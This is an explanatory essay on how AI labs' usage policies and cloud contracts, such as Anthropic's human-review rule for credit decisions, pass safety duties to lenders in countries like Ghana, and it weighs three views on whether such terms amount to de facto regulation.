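# How safety obligations travel to rule-taking countries through cloud and model contracts

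## How safety duties are written into AI contracts and passed down to customers

A few companies, known as *frontier labs*, develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Businesses and public bodies elsewhere mostly rent the models. They send text, images or records over the internet to a model on the supplier's servers and pay for the answers. The supplier attaches conditions, such as a ban on using the model to design weapons and a requirement that a person check certain decisions before the customer acts on them. Because these conditions are terms of a contract, they apply wherever the customer is, including in countries with no law on AI.

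A *rule-taking country*, or importing state, buys AI made elsewhere and has little say over the rules that come with it. The supplier answers to the law of its *home state*, which for most frontier labs and large cloud companies is the United States. If an American contract determines how a bank in Accra may use AI, its terms may also amount to *de facto regulation*, meaning rules that work like law for the people they cover although no legislature in their country passed them. Whether they do is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns what the contracts contain, whom they bind and what a supplier can do about a breach.

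### The parties and their documents

A hypothetical lender in Ghana can illustrate how real contract terms apply. It wants Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, to decide loan applications. The lender runs its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and gets Claude through Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service for choosing and running AI models.

Anthropic is the lab here and Microsoft is the cloud company, which provides the account and login and handles billing. A reseller, typically a local firm that sells and supports cloud accounts, often stands between the cloud company and the buyer. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that builds a model into a product or service. The end user is whoever types into that product, perhaps a loan officer at a branch or an applicant using the lender's phone app. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*,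 Anthropic rather than Microsoft operates the model and is the data processor (the party that handles personal data on a customer's behalf), even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines.

Microsoft lists four documents that govern Claude in Foundry: Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, Usage Policy and Supported Regions Policy, and Microsoft's own Product Terms for Azure. A *usage policy*, also called an acceptable use policy, lists what customers may not do with a model and what safeguards they must add. The trust and safety clause in Anthropic's commercial terms requires customers and their users to comply with the Usage Policy and the Supported Regions Policy when using the service, so a breach of either policy is a breach of contract.

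An organisation can accept these terms without anyone there reading them. Microsoft publishes a starter kit for deploying Claude, in which an engineer types the organisation's legal name, country code and industry into a settings file and then runs one command. That command accepts Anthropic's marketplace terms on the organisation's behalf, with no separate click. The default country is "US" and the default industry is "technology". Microsoft tells customers to correct these defaults, but an engineer at a lender in Accra who leaves them unchanged declares the lender to be an American technology company.

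| Document | Whom it binds | What it does for the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Commercial Terms | The lender and its users | Makes Anthropic's policies part of the contract |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy | Anyone who submits inputs to Claude | Bans some uses; requires human review and disclosure for credit |
| Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy | The lender and anyone it gives access to | Decides which countries and owners may buy |
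| Microsoft's Product Terms | The lender | Makes the lender answerable for third parties who use its product |
| Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct | The lender, its users and its applications | Adds oversight, testing, disclosure and a feedback channel |

A *supported-regions policy* is a supplier's list of the countries where customers may use its service. The lender in Ghana can probably buy Claude through Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* lists Ghana among the 95 countries that had access to the consumer chatbot when Claude 2 was the current model. In March 2026 Microsoft offered Claude in Foundry in all the countries it calls Microsoft Managed Countries except Belarus and Russia. Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider (CSP) program regional markets and currencies* lists Ghana as a market where resellers sell its cloud, but whether Ghana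 counts as "managed" for marketplace purchases still needs to be confirmed. Anthropic's own list on the day of purchase also matters, because Microsoft requires a billing account in a country where Anthropic offers the models.

Two further conditions could prevent the lender from buying Claude. In June 2026 Microsoft offered Claude only to customers on its enterprise agreements, not to those who subscribed through resellers. A small lender that buys Azure from a reseller in Accra would have had to sign up with Microsoft directly, on terms meant for large organisations. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also bars sales to companies more than 50 per cent owned from an unsupported region such as China, wherever they operate. A Ghanaian lender with a Chinese majority shareholder therefore cannot buy Claude, even if all its customers and employees are Ghanaian.

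### Bans

These documents contain three kinds of duties: outright bans, safeguards the customer must add, and access that depends on the supplier's approval.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, starts with bans that apply to all customers and all uses. These include bans on weapons, malware, attacks on critical infrastructure, sexual material involving children, election deception and mass disinformation. Such bans rarely distinguish between countries, though Microsoft's ban on facial recognition for police departments in the United States is an exception. Anthropic defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction".

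Several of Anthropic's bans would affect a lender's ordinary business. The company explicitly prohibits predatory lending and abusive debt collection. It also prohibits tracking people through their location, movements or communications without their consent, so the lender may not use Claude to locate a defaulter from phone records. A loan app that used Claude to write messages shaming a late payer in front of her relatives would fall under the ban on humiliating individuals.

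The wording of these contracts is delicate when it comes to credit scoring. Lenders without formal credit records may use other signals, such as how a person uses a phone or pays small bills. Anthropic bans scores based on a person's "trustworthiness or social behavior" unless the person has been notified or has consented, so a lender that gives notice can go ahead. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit classifying or profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits, with no exception for consent. Microsoft bars "predictive profiling" that would lead to unfavourable treatment of certain persons. Read literally, this would cover every credit score that leads to a refusal. Microsoft presumably does not mean it so broadly, but its code has no definition that would settle the matter, and Microsoft interprets the code.

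Suppliers also ban different uses. Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement, though it may write separate terms for some governments. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved. So a police force in an importing state may find that one lab bans a use that another would consider approving.

### Safeguards the customer must add

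For riskier uses that it does permit, Anthropic requires two things: a qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the individual concerned must learn that AI was involved. These duties cover eleven areas, among them medicine, insurance, housing, employment, public benefits and credit. (A separate set of duties covers machines that Claude controls, where a person must be able to stop the equipment at any time.)

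The credit entry covers approving or denying a loan, setting its amount, rate or limit, reducing or closing an existing one, and producing a credit score used in any of these decisions. If an applicant asks for 5,000 cedis, Claude's recommendation is high-risk under the policy whether it is to lend the full amount, lend 3,000, or refuse. Before the lender acts on the recommendation, someone with the training or experience to judge it must review it meaningfully and have the authority to change it. If Ghanaian law requires a licence for that work, the reviewer needs the licence. A call-centre worker who clicks "confirm" on a queue of results would not meet the review requirement. The lender must also tell the applicant clearly that it used AI to produce the recommendation.

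Anthropic exempts decisions wholly favourable to the individual from human review, but only in four cases: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Credit is not on the list, so a person must review loan approvals as well as refusals. Anthropic gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a loan is also a debt, and approval at a ruinous interest rate does not benefit the borrower. The 3,000-cedi offer would not qualify even if credit were on the list, because a reduced amount does not count as wholly favourable.

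The omission costs the lender money. If it gets 2,000 applications a day and an officer needs five minutes for each, review takes about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time officers. If the lender approved half of the applications and could pay those out without review, it would need about half as many officers. Lenders would especially want to automate instant small loans, but under this clause they can't fully do so with Claude.

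The policy itself leaves a way around these duties, though. They do not apply to internal summaries or analysis that are not the final recommendation, or to a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgment about the individual. The lender could have Claude read payslips and bank statements, extract the income figures, and leave the decision to its own scoring formula. That seems a fair place to draw the line. A two-paragraph summary of the file for a hurried loan officer is a harder case, because it can decide the outcome in practice while still formally counting as internal analysis.

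Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy applied the high-risk duties only to consumer-facing outputs, so a lender that used Claude only in its back office could have argued that it was exempt. The current version applies the duties to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation.

OpenAI's equivalent rule bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in credit and other sensitive areas "without human review". OpenAI does not require the reviewer to be qualified, and its usage policies do not require customers to tell the applicant about the AI. A lender that switched from Claude to an OpenAI model would therefore face a less strict rule for the same loan.

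Because the lender buys through Foundry, it also has to follow Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, whose version 2.0 dates from April 2025. Microsoft designed the code to fit better with emerging AI regulation and gives the European Union's AI Act as its example, so some of the duties that reach Accra have a European model. The code overlaps with Anthropic's policy in several places. Applications that may seriously affect a person's financial position need "appropriate human oversight", and customers must disclose AI-generated decisions so that nobody takes them for a human's. Like Anthropic, Microsoft also forbids practices that exploit people's economic situation. Other duties in the code go beyond what Anthropic asks of a lender. The lender must:

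- test the application thoroughly and continuously;
- put technical controls on what goes into the model and what comes out;
- detect fraudulent accounts and secure access to the system;
- give users a channel for reporting problems, and respond reasonably to what they report.

If the lender lets the system pay out loans by itself, the lender must add controls that let staff monitor the system's actions, spot anomalies and step in, and must document how the system reaches its decisions.

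Microsoft's oversight rule may also close part of the gap left by the summary exemption, because it applies to the whole application and its possible effects on someone's finances, while Anthropic's duties apply to the recommendation. But "appropriate" oversight is a looser standard than review of each decision by a qualified person. A lender that wants to satisfy both texts has to follow the stricter one on each point.

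### Access that depends on approval

Microsoft requires customers to register before using certain services, which it calls Limited Access Services. These include face recognition, custom synthetic voices and the option to loosen content filters. Under Microsoft's Product Terms, a customer may use the service only for the purposes named on the registration form and must answer a request to re-verify the details within ten business days. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a review of the June changes by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that customers also needed a Microsoft account team to be eligible at the time, which many small firms in small markets are unlikely to have.

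Labs do the same with their most dangerous capabilities. According to Microsoft, Claude Mythos, a model strong in cybersecurity, was available in Foundry only as a research preview, and Anthropic alone decided who got access. Anthropic also runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved customers adjusted versions of the automatic blocks that stop other users. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security and intelligence work and, since November 2026, for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. The Ghanaian lender would not need that approval to put an OpenAI model inside its loan app, but a start-up in Accra would need it to sell local firms a general gateway to OpenAI's models.

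In its early years, OpenAI normally reviewed applications before launch and had developers register them. In November 2022 it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its policies. This moved most of the checking until after launch and made the written policy more important, since no one at OpenAI looks at most customers' products beforehand.

### How the duties pass to the next customer

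AI labs and cloud providers have direct contracts with only some of the people who use their models. They reach the others through *flow-down* clauses, which require customers to impose the same duties on their own customers and users.

Microsoft's version is in its clause on a "Customer Solution", a product that a customer builds on Azure. The customer may let third parties use Azure through that product, but is responsible for "ensuring that third parties who access, use or distribute" it comply with Microsoft's terms and with all applicable laws. Anthropic words its policy to cover everyone directly, including customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. It is doubtful how much legal force this wording has against someone who never agreed to the policy. In practice, the policy's force comes through the deployer, because Anthropic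 can act against the lender if the lender's users misuse Claude.

Suppose the lender buys loan software from a Nairobi company instead of building its own, and that company runs the software on Claude in Foundry. The Nairobi company then holds the Microsoft contract, and the lender may never see Anthropic's policy unless the company passes it on.

Software companies pass such rules on, sometimes very simply. Optro, whose software uses several suppliers' models, publishes *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), which is little more than a table of links to the policies of Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud. For Microsoft, it lists the Generative AI Services Code of Conduct, which Microsoft had folded into its current code in February 2025. Databricks, a data company, has hosted a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its own documentation, and OpenAI replaced that text in November 2026.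 These slips are small, and a link may well lead to the right page. But a customer two steps removed from the lab depends on its supplier to keep the rules current, while the upstream supplier expects compliance with the latest version.

In June 2026 Microsoft extended the code of conduct it passes down to customers to cover partner models in Foundry, such as Anthropic's Claude. Until then, SAMexpert explains, the code covered only Microsoft's AI services and the outside models that Microsoft itself sold. Anthropic sells Claude through Foundry as a partner model, which the contract calls a "Non-Microsoft Product". The Product Terms still classify partner models that way for other purposes, but now add that they "will be deemed Microsoft AI Services" for the purposes of the code. As a result, the lender's loan application falls under two sets of conduct rules from two American companies. Microsoft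 also treats third-party models in Azure Databricks, another service on the same cloud, as non-Microsoft products, but the clause on them does not include this addition.

Suppliers can choose to go further. For one remote-desktop product, Microsoft requires its customers to sign end users to prescribed terms that name Microsoft as an "intended third-party beneficiary", with the right to enforce the terms and verify compliance. This gives Microsoft a *third-party right*, which lets someone who did not sign a contract enforce part of it.

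### Borrowers, regulators and local law

The borrower has no comparable right. The duties of review and disclosure exist to protect her, but she has signed nothing with Anthropic or Microsoft, and neither company's policy gives her a claim against the lender if it skips them. Yet if she types into the lender's app, she counts as a user of Claude, and Anthropic's bans are meant to apply to her. The lender must tell her that it used AI but does not have to name Anthropic or Claude, so she may not know whose bans these are, and she may have no way of finding out which policy the lender has broken or whom to write to. The nearest thing to a remedy is the feedback channel that Microsoft requires, but it is for users of the application, and someone who applied on paper at a branch may not count as one.

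The Bank of Ghana, which supervises the country's banks, is not a party either. It can enforce Ghanaian law against a lender it supervises, but not Anthropic's policy. The three suppliers' policies do not require anyone to inform a national financial regulator of a breach. The reporting the suppliers do promise concerns child sexual abuse, which Anthropic reports to the relevant authorities and OpenAI reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation.

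Anthropic writes that its high-risk requirements "do not replace local legal requirements and restrictions", and that users should "always default to following local laws" where those conflict with the policy or add to it. So if Ghana required lenders to give written reasons for every refusal, the lender would have to do so as well as meet Anthropic's review and disclosure requirements.

Even if Ghanaian law allowed fully automatic loan approvals, the contract would still seem to require the lender to have an officer review the loan. Local law displaces the policy only where obeying both is impossible. Here the lender could obey both, because the law would permit automatic approval without requiring it. Ghana's legislature can therefore add to the duties that come with Claude, but it cannot relax them merely by being more permissive.

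Local law also enters the contracts through clauses on legal compliance. Anthropic bans any use that violates the laws of the user's jurisdiction, and Microsoft makes the lender responsible for ensuring that those who use its product comply with the law. A breach of Ghana's lending rules is therefore also a breach of the lender's contracts with both American companies, and either could cut the lender off for it, though neither is required to.

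### What a supplier can do about a breach

If Anthropic suspects a violation, its policy allows it to warn the customer, or to throttle (slow down or cap requests), limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. Microsoft may, "at Microsoft's sole discretion", withdraw a service from a customer that has violated its code. For Limited Access Services, a customer that no longer meets the eligibility criteria normally gets twelve months' notice, while one that breaks the terms may lose access without warning, though only as far as is reasonably necessary. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose other penalties, and lets customers appeal.

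Responsibility for detecting abuse is also divided unevenly. Microsoft temporarily stores what customers send to the models it sells itself so that it can look for abuse, but those terms do not cover partner models such as Claude. Microsoft also told customers in June 2026 that Foundry supplied no built-in content filter for Claude at deployment and that they should configure their own. Monitoring the lender's traffic is therefore mainly Anthropic's job. Anthropic could see Claude recommend refusing a loan, but it could not easily see whether a loan officer read the recommendation or just clicked through, or whether the applicant ever got her notice.

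For a lender that runs its loan desk on Claude, suspension by Anthropic would be severe, quite possibly worse than a regulator's fine. But it would not help an applicant whom the lender had wrongly refused. None of the three policies provides for compensation or a fresh decision on the loan, so the refusal would stand even if Anthropic closed the lender's account.

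## Three views of what these contracts amount to

If the Bank of Ghana required lenders to have a qualified person review every AI loan recommendation, and punished those that didn't, people would readily call it regulation. They disagree about whether it is regulation when Anthropic does the same by contract, partly because they define the term differently.

### A test for de facto regulation

Contract terms work as de facto regulation when they are general, hold in practice, are enforced, and protect people who did not sign the contract.

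A term is general if it applies to everyone in the same position. Anthropic's ban on predatory lending looks general, since it applies to every lender that uses Claude. Special terms for one government, or looser terms for one country, make the rules less general.

A term holds in practice if deployers do what it requires for any reason, whether or not it is enforced. A lender may well follow an easy rule that nobody checks, such as adding a line about AI to its loan app. It may ignore a more demanding one, such as human review, even though the supplier occasionally closes an account. A rule counts as enforced only if someone looks for breaches and the consequences are likely enough that deployers take them into account.

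The last condition is that the rule protects people like the loan applicant by leaving them safer than they would be without it. A right to sue would make the protection firmer, but the condition does not require one. A country's brake standards, for example, protect passengers even if they can't sue over them.

Authorship is not part of the test. By definition, no legislature in the importing country passed these rules, so requiring one would decide the result in advance. Authorship still matters, because people can have good reason to resent a rule that works like law. The result may well be mixed. Terms can pass in medicine but fail in policing, or meet three of the conditions but not the fourth.

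### View one: contracts do the work of regulation

People who hold this view point out that many countries that buy AI have no law on it and have contracts instead. Lawyers call this *private ordering*, meaning rule-making by private parties through contracts, licences and policies. In *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) compared the terms of 13 generative AI services as they stood in early 2023, including ChatGPT, China's Ernie Bot and the Russian image app Lensa. They judged private ordering "probably the most significant current form of governance" for such models. In their 2024 working paper, *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, they link that judgment to the fact that new rules had yet to take effect in a number of countries.

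Edwards and colleagues expected terms to vary with the provider's size and country, but found much the same clauses everywhere. Lensa, though Russian, invited copyright complaints under an American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Nine of the 13 services referred in their privacy policies to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The team suspects that large providers already had terms written for an international market and that small ones copied what they saw on social media sites. This supports the claim that the rules are general, but it is weaker evidence for anything else, because the team studied consumer terms, could not obtain contracts between businesses, and concentrated on copyright and privacy rather than dangerous uses.

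Contracts carried public-interest rules across borders long before generative AI. Vandenbergh (2007), in *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, examined 74 of the largest firms in eight sectors, including discount retail, cars, computers and timber. He found that 53 per cent of them, accounting for $2.2 trillion of the group's $2.8 trillion in sales, imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. Wal-Mart, for instance, had decided to require a sustainability certificate for the wild-caught fish in its North American shops, so even a fleet from a country with weak fishing laws had to meet the standard to supply those shops.

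Vandenbergh argues that such contracts count as governance because they do a job people normally give to the state, restraining firms from causing environmental harm. He concedes that they do not count if governance requires a government to take part or an electorate to hold someone to account. The four conditions above are also based on what contracts do.

Lin (2009), in *Legal transplants through private contracting*, describes the process as a kind of *legal transplant*, comparative lawyers' term for one country adopting a rule from another. Scholars of transplants usually study legislatures and courts, but Lin argues that companies also transplant law, both public and private, when they write codes of conduct for their suppliers. She examines how this worked in China. Microsoft's AI code of conduct, which follows a European model, fits her description fairly well because it reaches a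 Ghanaian lender through a cloud account rather than Ghana's legislature.

How much a transplanted rule adds depends on its type. In Vandenbergh's sample, 24 firms set their own environmental standards, which can help even where local law is lax. Twenty-two required compliance with local law, which helps only if that law is adequate and enforced. Twelve required suppliers to run an environmental management system, and he found it unclear whether this reduced pollution. Some firms did more than one of these. AI contracts contain all three types. Anthropic's review rule for loans is a standard the company set itself. Its instruction to follow local law gives Ghanaian borrowers no more than Ghana's legislature has already given them. Microsoft's demands for continuous testing and monitoring resemble the management systems, and it is similarly hard to say how much a borrower gains from them.

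The comparison is flawed because in a supply chain the buyer binds the seller, whereas in AI the seller binds the buyer. Wal-Mart can take its orders to another fishery, but a lab that enforces its policy against a customer gives up that customer's money. Vandenbergh also looked at bank lending, which is a closer match because the supplier sets the conditions. Forty-one large private banks, with about 74 per cent of the world's lending for big construction and extraction projects, had adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental rules for such loans. Of the credit agreements he studied, 88 per cent required the borrower to obey environmental law, and 15 per cent required more than the law did.

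He also retells a case from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell that shows what control over access can do. Oil tankers used to discharge oily ballast water at sea, and shipowners largely ignored a treaty that limited the discharges. They complied far more often with a later rule that required pollution-control equipment. Insurers and the societies that classify ships could deny a tanker without the equipment the insurance and certificates it needed to trade. A lab or a cloud company has similar control, since a lender's app stops working when its account is closed. But the parallel holds best for things a supplier can observe, and a supplier can't observe how carefully a loan officer reads a file.

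### Why a supplier would apply strict rules everywhere

None of this explains why a company would extend protections to customers in countries that do not demand them. The best-known answer comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, she set out to explain how EU rules take hold far outside Europe without treaties or the cooperation of other states. Interviewed later, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction has to meet:

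- **Market size.** It has a consumer market so large and wealthy that global companies cannot afford to leave.
- **Regulatory capacity.** It has built institutions with the skill and the powers to turn that market into influence over companies.
- **Strict rules.** It has the political will to use those institutions. Bradford thinks the United States could have done so, but had been unwilling to regulate since the early 1990s, with signs of a change of heart by 2021.
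- **Targets that cannot move away.** Capital can leave for a country with lighter rules, but consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to accept the rules there.
- **Indivisibility.** Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to run a different one in each market.

The last condition matters most for countries like Ghana because it extends the rules beyond Europe. Bradford gives several reasons why a company might be unable or unwilling to divide its business. Some are legal, since two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some are technical, as when engineers design privacy into a product. Others are economic, because a single production line is cheaper. She adds reputation, because a company may not want its other customers to learn that it takes better care of Europeans.

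Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted her conditions to ask whether the EU's planned AI Act would spread in this way. They added that the market needs companies that sell in many countries, preferably a few large ones, and they looked at how customers outside Europe would react to the stricter product. They also turned indivisibility into a comparison of profits. A company that has already built a version that complies with EU rules will sell it elsewhere too if

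$$R_s - V_s > R_l - V_l - F - D$$

$R_s$ and $R_l$ are the revenues outside the EU from the strict version and from a looser one, and $V_s$ and $V_l$ are the compliance costs that grow with each version's sales. $F$ is the fixed cost of making the looser version comply with other countries' rules, and $D$ is the cost of maintaining two products instead of one. The fixed cost of the strict version does not appear because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

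Suppose a lab could earn $100 million a year in revenue outside the EU with a looser model, or $97 million with the strict one, which also costs $2 million more to run. The strict model would then make $5 million less, before counting the cost of a second version. If a separate looser version would add $4 million in duplicated engineering and $2 million in fixed compliance costs, the lab does better selling the strict one everywhere. If customers disliked the strict model enough to cut that revenue to $90 million, the lab would do better with two versions.

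Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread to other countries. They estimated that the EU had at least 15 per cent of the global AI market. They thought the spread was most likely for medical devices and other products already under EU safety rules, and plausible for software that manages workers. Duties to document a system, manage its risks and make it accurate and secure seemed more likely to spread than bans, because a company can comply with a European ban by not selling the product in Europe. These were forecasts based on the 2021 draft of the Act. Measured evidence of EU rules spreading abroad, known as the Brussels effect, comes mostly from data protection.

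They did not expect the effect to reach credit scoring, which they saw as a largely national business with few companies checking credit across borders. But they made an exception for national industries that come to rely on general models from multinational companies, if those models have to change to meet EU requirements. A Ghanaian loan app that runs on Claude is such a case. They also foresaw that compliance could become a contractual duty, but they imagined deployers demanding compliant models from the labs, whereas the lender's contracts place most of the duties on the lender.

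Their inequality also suggests that some kinds of safeguard should spread further than others. If developers have to build a safeguard in during training, a second version of the model without it is expensive, so $D$ is large. For a clause in a usage policy, $D$ is close to zero. Anthropic could drop the human review requirement for African lenders by adding a sentence, and Microsoft's ban on facial recognition for American police already applies in only one country. So if labs keep one text for the whole world, the cost of a second text can't be the main reason. The reason might be reputation, the difficulty of enforcing many versions, or that the staff who write the policy believe in it.

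The main weakness of this view is that almost nothing forces a supplier to care about the people its rules protect. In Vandenbergh's cases the pressure came largely from consumers in rich countries, often backed by campaign groups. The hardware chain Home Depot adopted its timber rules after hundreds of protests, and its rival Lowe's then reportedly needed only two phone calls to follow. Similar protests in San Francisco over loan approvals in Accra seem unlikely. Vandenbergh also found that outsiders played little or no part in setting or enforcing requirements, and saw little sign that these reached beyond the first tier of suppliers.

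Vandenbergh replies by asking "as compared to what?" He compared private contracts with markets that had no private rules and with national and international regulation, which had mostly failed to protect fisheries, forests and the climate. He concluded that a flawed contract was often better than either. For a country with no AI law, the equivalent comparison is between a lender that uses Claude under a review rule and one that uses it without such a rule. The reply is strong if the country would otherwise have no rule. It is much weaker if the country would otherwise have passed its own law, and Vandenbergh accepts that private contracts may sometimes delay or displace public regulation.

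### View two: contracts are private terms, not regulation

Critics of the first view read the same documents as a company managing its own risk. The study by Edwards and colleagues supports them too. In almost every service they examined, the terms put the risk of copyright infringement on the user. OpenAI also required users to indemnify it (cover its losses) if their use of ChatGPT led to a claim. The licence for the image model Stable Diffusion capped any liability at $100. The team used the term "platformisation paradigm" for what they concluded was happening: AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral go-betweens, as social media platforms had done twenty years earlier, although an AI company's own model produces the content.

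A sceptic can read the human review rule in the same way. If a lender wrongly refuses a loan on Claude's advice, Anthropic can say that it told the lender to have a person check. The rule may still help the borrower, since the same clause can protect both the company and other people. But the company has little reason to act on a breach that harms only the borrower.

The supplier can also waive or rewrite its rules. Siegmann and Anderljung recorded that in 2022 OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 ruled out applications that helped determine eligibility for credit, and remarked that companies might relax such limits as the market grew. By November 2026 OpenAI allowed customers to use its models for credit decisions with human review. The change may well have been sensible, given how much the models had improved, but it loosened a restriction on lending software in every country where OpenAI sells,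 and no government had to agree to it.

Alais (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, bases his argument on a more dramatic case. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it removed its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the department carried out its threat within a day. Alais sees the episode as evidence of weakness, though many people took it as proof that the company's rules were effective. He writes that a protection that lasted because one executive was willing to lose money is "a single point of failure", and that rights that depend on such goodwill are "discretions" that "can be revoked".

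Alais objects to the process as much as the outcome. He calls the arrangement "governance by procurement" because governments and technology companies decide in private contracts what AI may do, and the people it affects have no formal way to contest the terms and no remedy. Within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI that apparently had similar safeguards. This does not reassure Alais, because the two companies negotiated separately, with no common framework and no independent verification of either deal.

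Alais would rather see human rights built into international technical standards, which bodies such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union develop with member states. He admits that a standard constrains only those who have to use it, and most AI deployments are not required to use one. A country could make a standard compulsory by law, but the obligation would then come from the law.

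The same remedies are missing from older supply contracts. According to Corporate Accountability Lab's *Worker Enforceable Supplier Codes of Conduct* (2021), contracts that explicitly give workers enforceable rights are "virtually nonexistent in global supply chains". The organisation also describes 14 American companies agreeing to put such rights into their contracts. So companies can give outsiders a claim by writing one into a code of conduct. A lab could do this for loan applicants, as Microsoft did for itself in its remote-desktop terms.

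The weak point of this view is that much public regulation also rests on discretion. Food inspectors decide which kitchens to visit, and ministries grant exemptions. Victims often can't sue under safety law, yet few people conclude that it isn't regulation. If lenders in Accra do put a qualified person on every file because of Anthropic's policy, borrowers benefit whatever Anthropic's motives were. The objection that such rules cannot count because nobody elected the company that wrote them concerns their legitimacy, not whether they work.

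The best reply is that a public regulator's discretion has limits that a company's lacks. In most legal systems a regulator has to act within a statute, an affected person can ask a court to review at least some of its decisions, and a legislature can replace its rules. Edwards and colleagues found few such limits in AI terms. Midjourney, the image-generation company, stated, "We are not a democracy," and providers reserved the right to judge for themselves whether a user had broken the rules and what the penalty should be.

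Public law can supply some of the missing limits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosts to explain their moderation rules clearly, give reasons for their decisions and have due regard for users' fundamental rights when enforcing their terms. Edwards and colleagues think that AI models as such probably fall outside the Act and want lawmakers to extend it. In China, developers must submit their terms of use to the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public, which Edwards and colleagues suggest could lead to "regulated contracts". These examples refine the second view by showing that private terms can become part of a regulatory system, but only through state action.

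### View three: what travels is the home state's power

The third group of critics would say that both sides focus on the wrong actor. In their view, the state backing the labs matters more than what the labs wrote in the contracts, and safety reaches an importing country only when it coincides with the backing state's interests.

Within weeks of Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon, Calixto made this case in *AI governance rules are being written without you*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. She discussed the standoff alongside two other events. Press reports said that American forces had used Claude in operations against Iran and in Venezuela, apparently beyond the limits Anthropic had set, though neither the company nor the Pentagon had confirmed the details. On 25 February 2026, the State Department instructed American diplomats to oppose other countries'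 "data sovereignty" measures, laws that keep data at home or under local control.

Calixto calls the result "algorithmic governance dependence". A country that adopts American AI gets productivity and modern services, but it also accepts decisions its government had no part in about which vendors count as trusted, what uses the contract permits and where the data must go. Calixto argues that a country can write an excellent data protection law and still govern only the surface. Her example of how hard this dependence is to escape is Latam-GPT, an open-source language model that Chile's national AI centre developed with contributions from fifteen Latin American countries to reflect the region's own languages and sources. It runs on Amazon's cloud until the region's planned supercomputer is ready.

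Cai and Guan (2026) explain this dependence in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They write that the United States shapes governance abroad in practice through its frontier labs, cloud infrastructure, export controls on chips and standards for assessing safety. They report that the United States has more than 4,400 data centres, compared with about 260 in all of Africa. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, the next highest country in their comparison. A government that depends on infrastructure in another country is badly placed to negotiate terms with that country.

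This view explains Anthropic's ownership rule better than the other two. When the rule shuts out a Ghanaian lender because its majority shareholder is Chinese, the lender's borrowers lose the human review and disclosure that would have come with Claude, and the lender probably turns to a model with fewer conditions. The rule makes sense as part of a rivalry between the United States and China, but not as protection for borrowers. The limits at the centre of the Pentagon dispute also have a national slant. One of them concerned mass *domestic* surveillance, and Alais asks what protects people in partner countries where American-contracted AI is used.

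Cai and Guan themselves take a less bleak view. They say the label "rule-taker" hides large differences between countries. India has a huge home market and its own digital public infrastructure, and Brazil can use forums such as the G20. Most members of the African Union use AI policy mainly to pursue development, while small island states often borrow their rules from international bodies. Cai and Guan say all of these countries have "limited but meaningful agency", which they can extend by acting through regional groups or adapting global principles to local institutions. They also recommend clauses against lock-in, so that a country can change supplier without losing its systems. On this account, dependence is a matter of degree, and a country with a large market can bargain for terms that Ghana could not get.

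The Fudan report, presented at China's World AI Conference, describes China's governance initiative and open models as an alternative, in warmer language than it uses for American firms. The logic of dependence is not specific to the United States, though. A country that moved its public services onto a Chinese cloud might well find the same problem with China as the home state.

This view has trouble explaining most of the contracts' requirements, which have no visible connection to American power. The US government has no evident interest in whether a loan officer in Accra reads a file before refusing a loan. The lender's duties on oversight and disclosure resemble European law more than any US federal law in force. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon and accepted the punishment, which is unlikely behavior for a lab that is merely an instrument of its government.

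Defenders of the third view can answer that it concerns who prevails in a conflict, and that rules on lending survive because no powerful state has a reason to object to them. The Pentagon dispute fits this answer fairly well. Anthropic kept to its terms, the government retaliated, and Alais reports that other major AI companies had already accepted the department's condition of "any lawful use". But the answer narrows the view from a claim about all AI contracts to a claim about the few cases where safety and the home state's interests collide. For ordinary loans, medical advice and school software, the third view then offers little argument against the first. It still implies that nobody should count on the rules in cases where a powerful government wants something else, which are likely to include policing, intelligence and war.

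### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions, and each of them has evidence to go on:

1. Do customers in every country get the same rules, or do suppliers keep the strict version for places where a regulator demands it?
2. Are the rules enforced, in the sense that suppliers look for breaches and act on them even when it costs them a good customer?
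3. Can a contract limit what a government does to its own people when that government is the customer?
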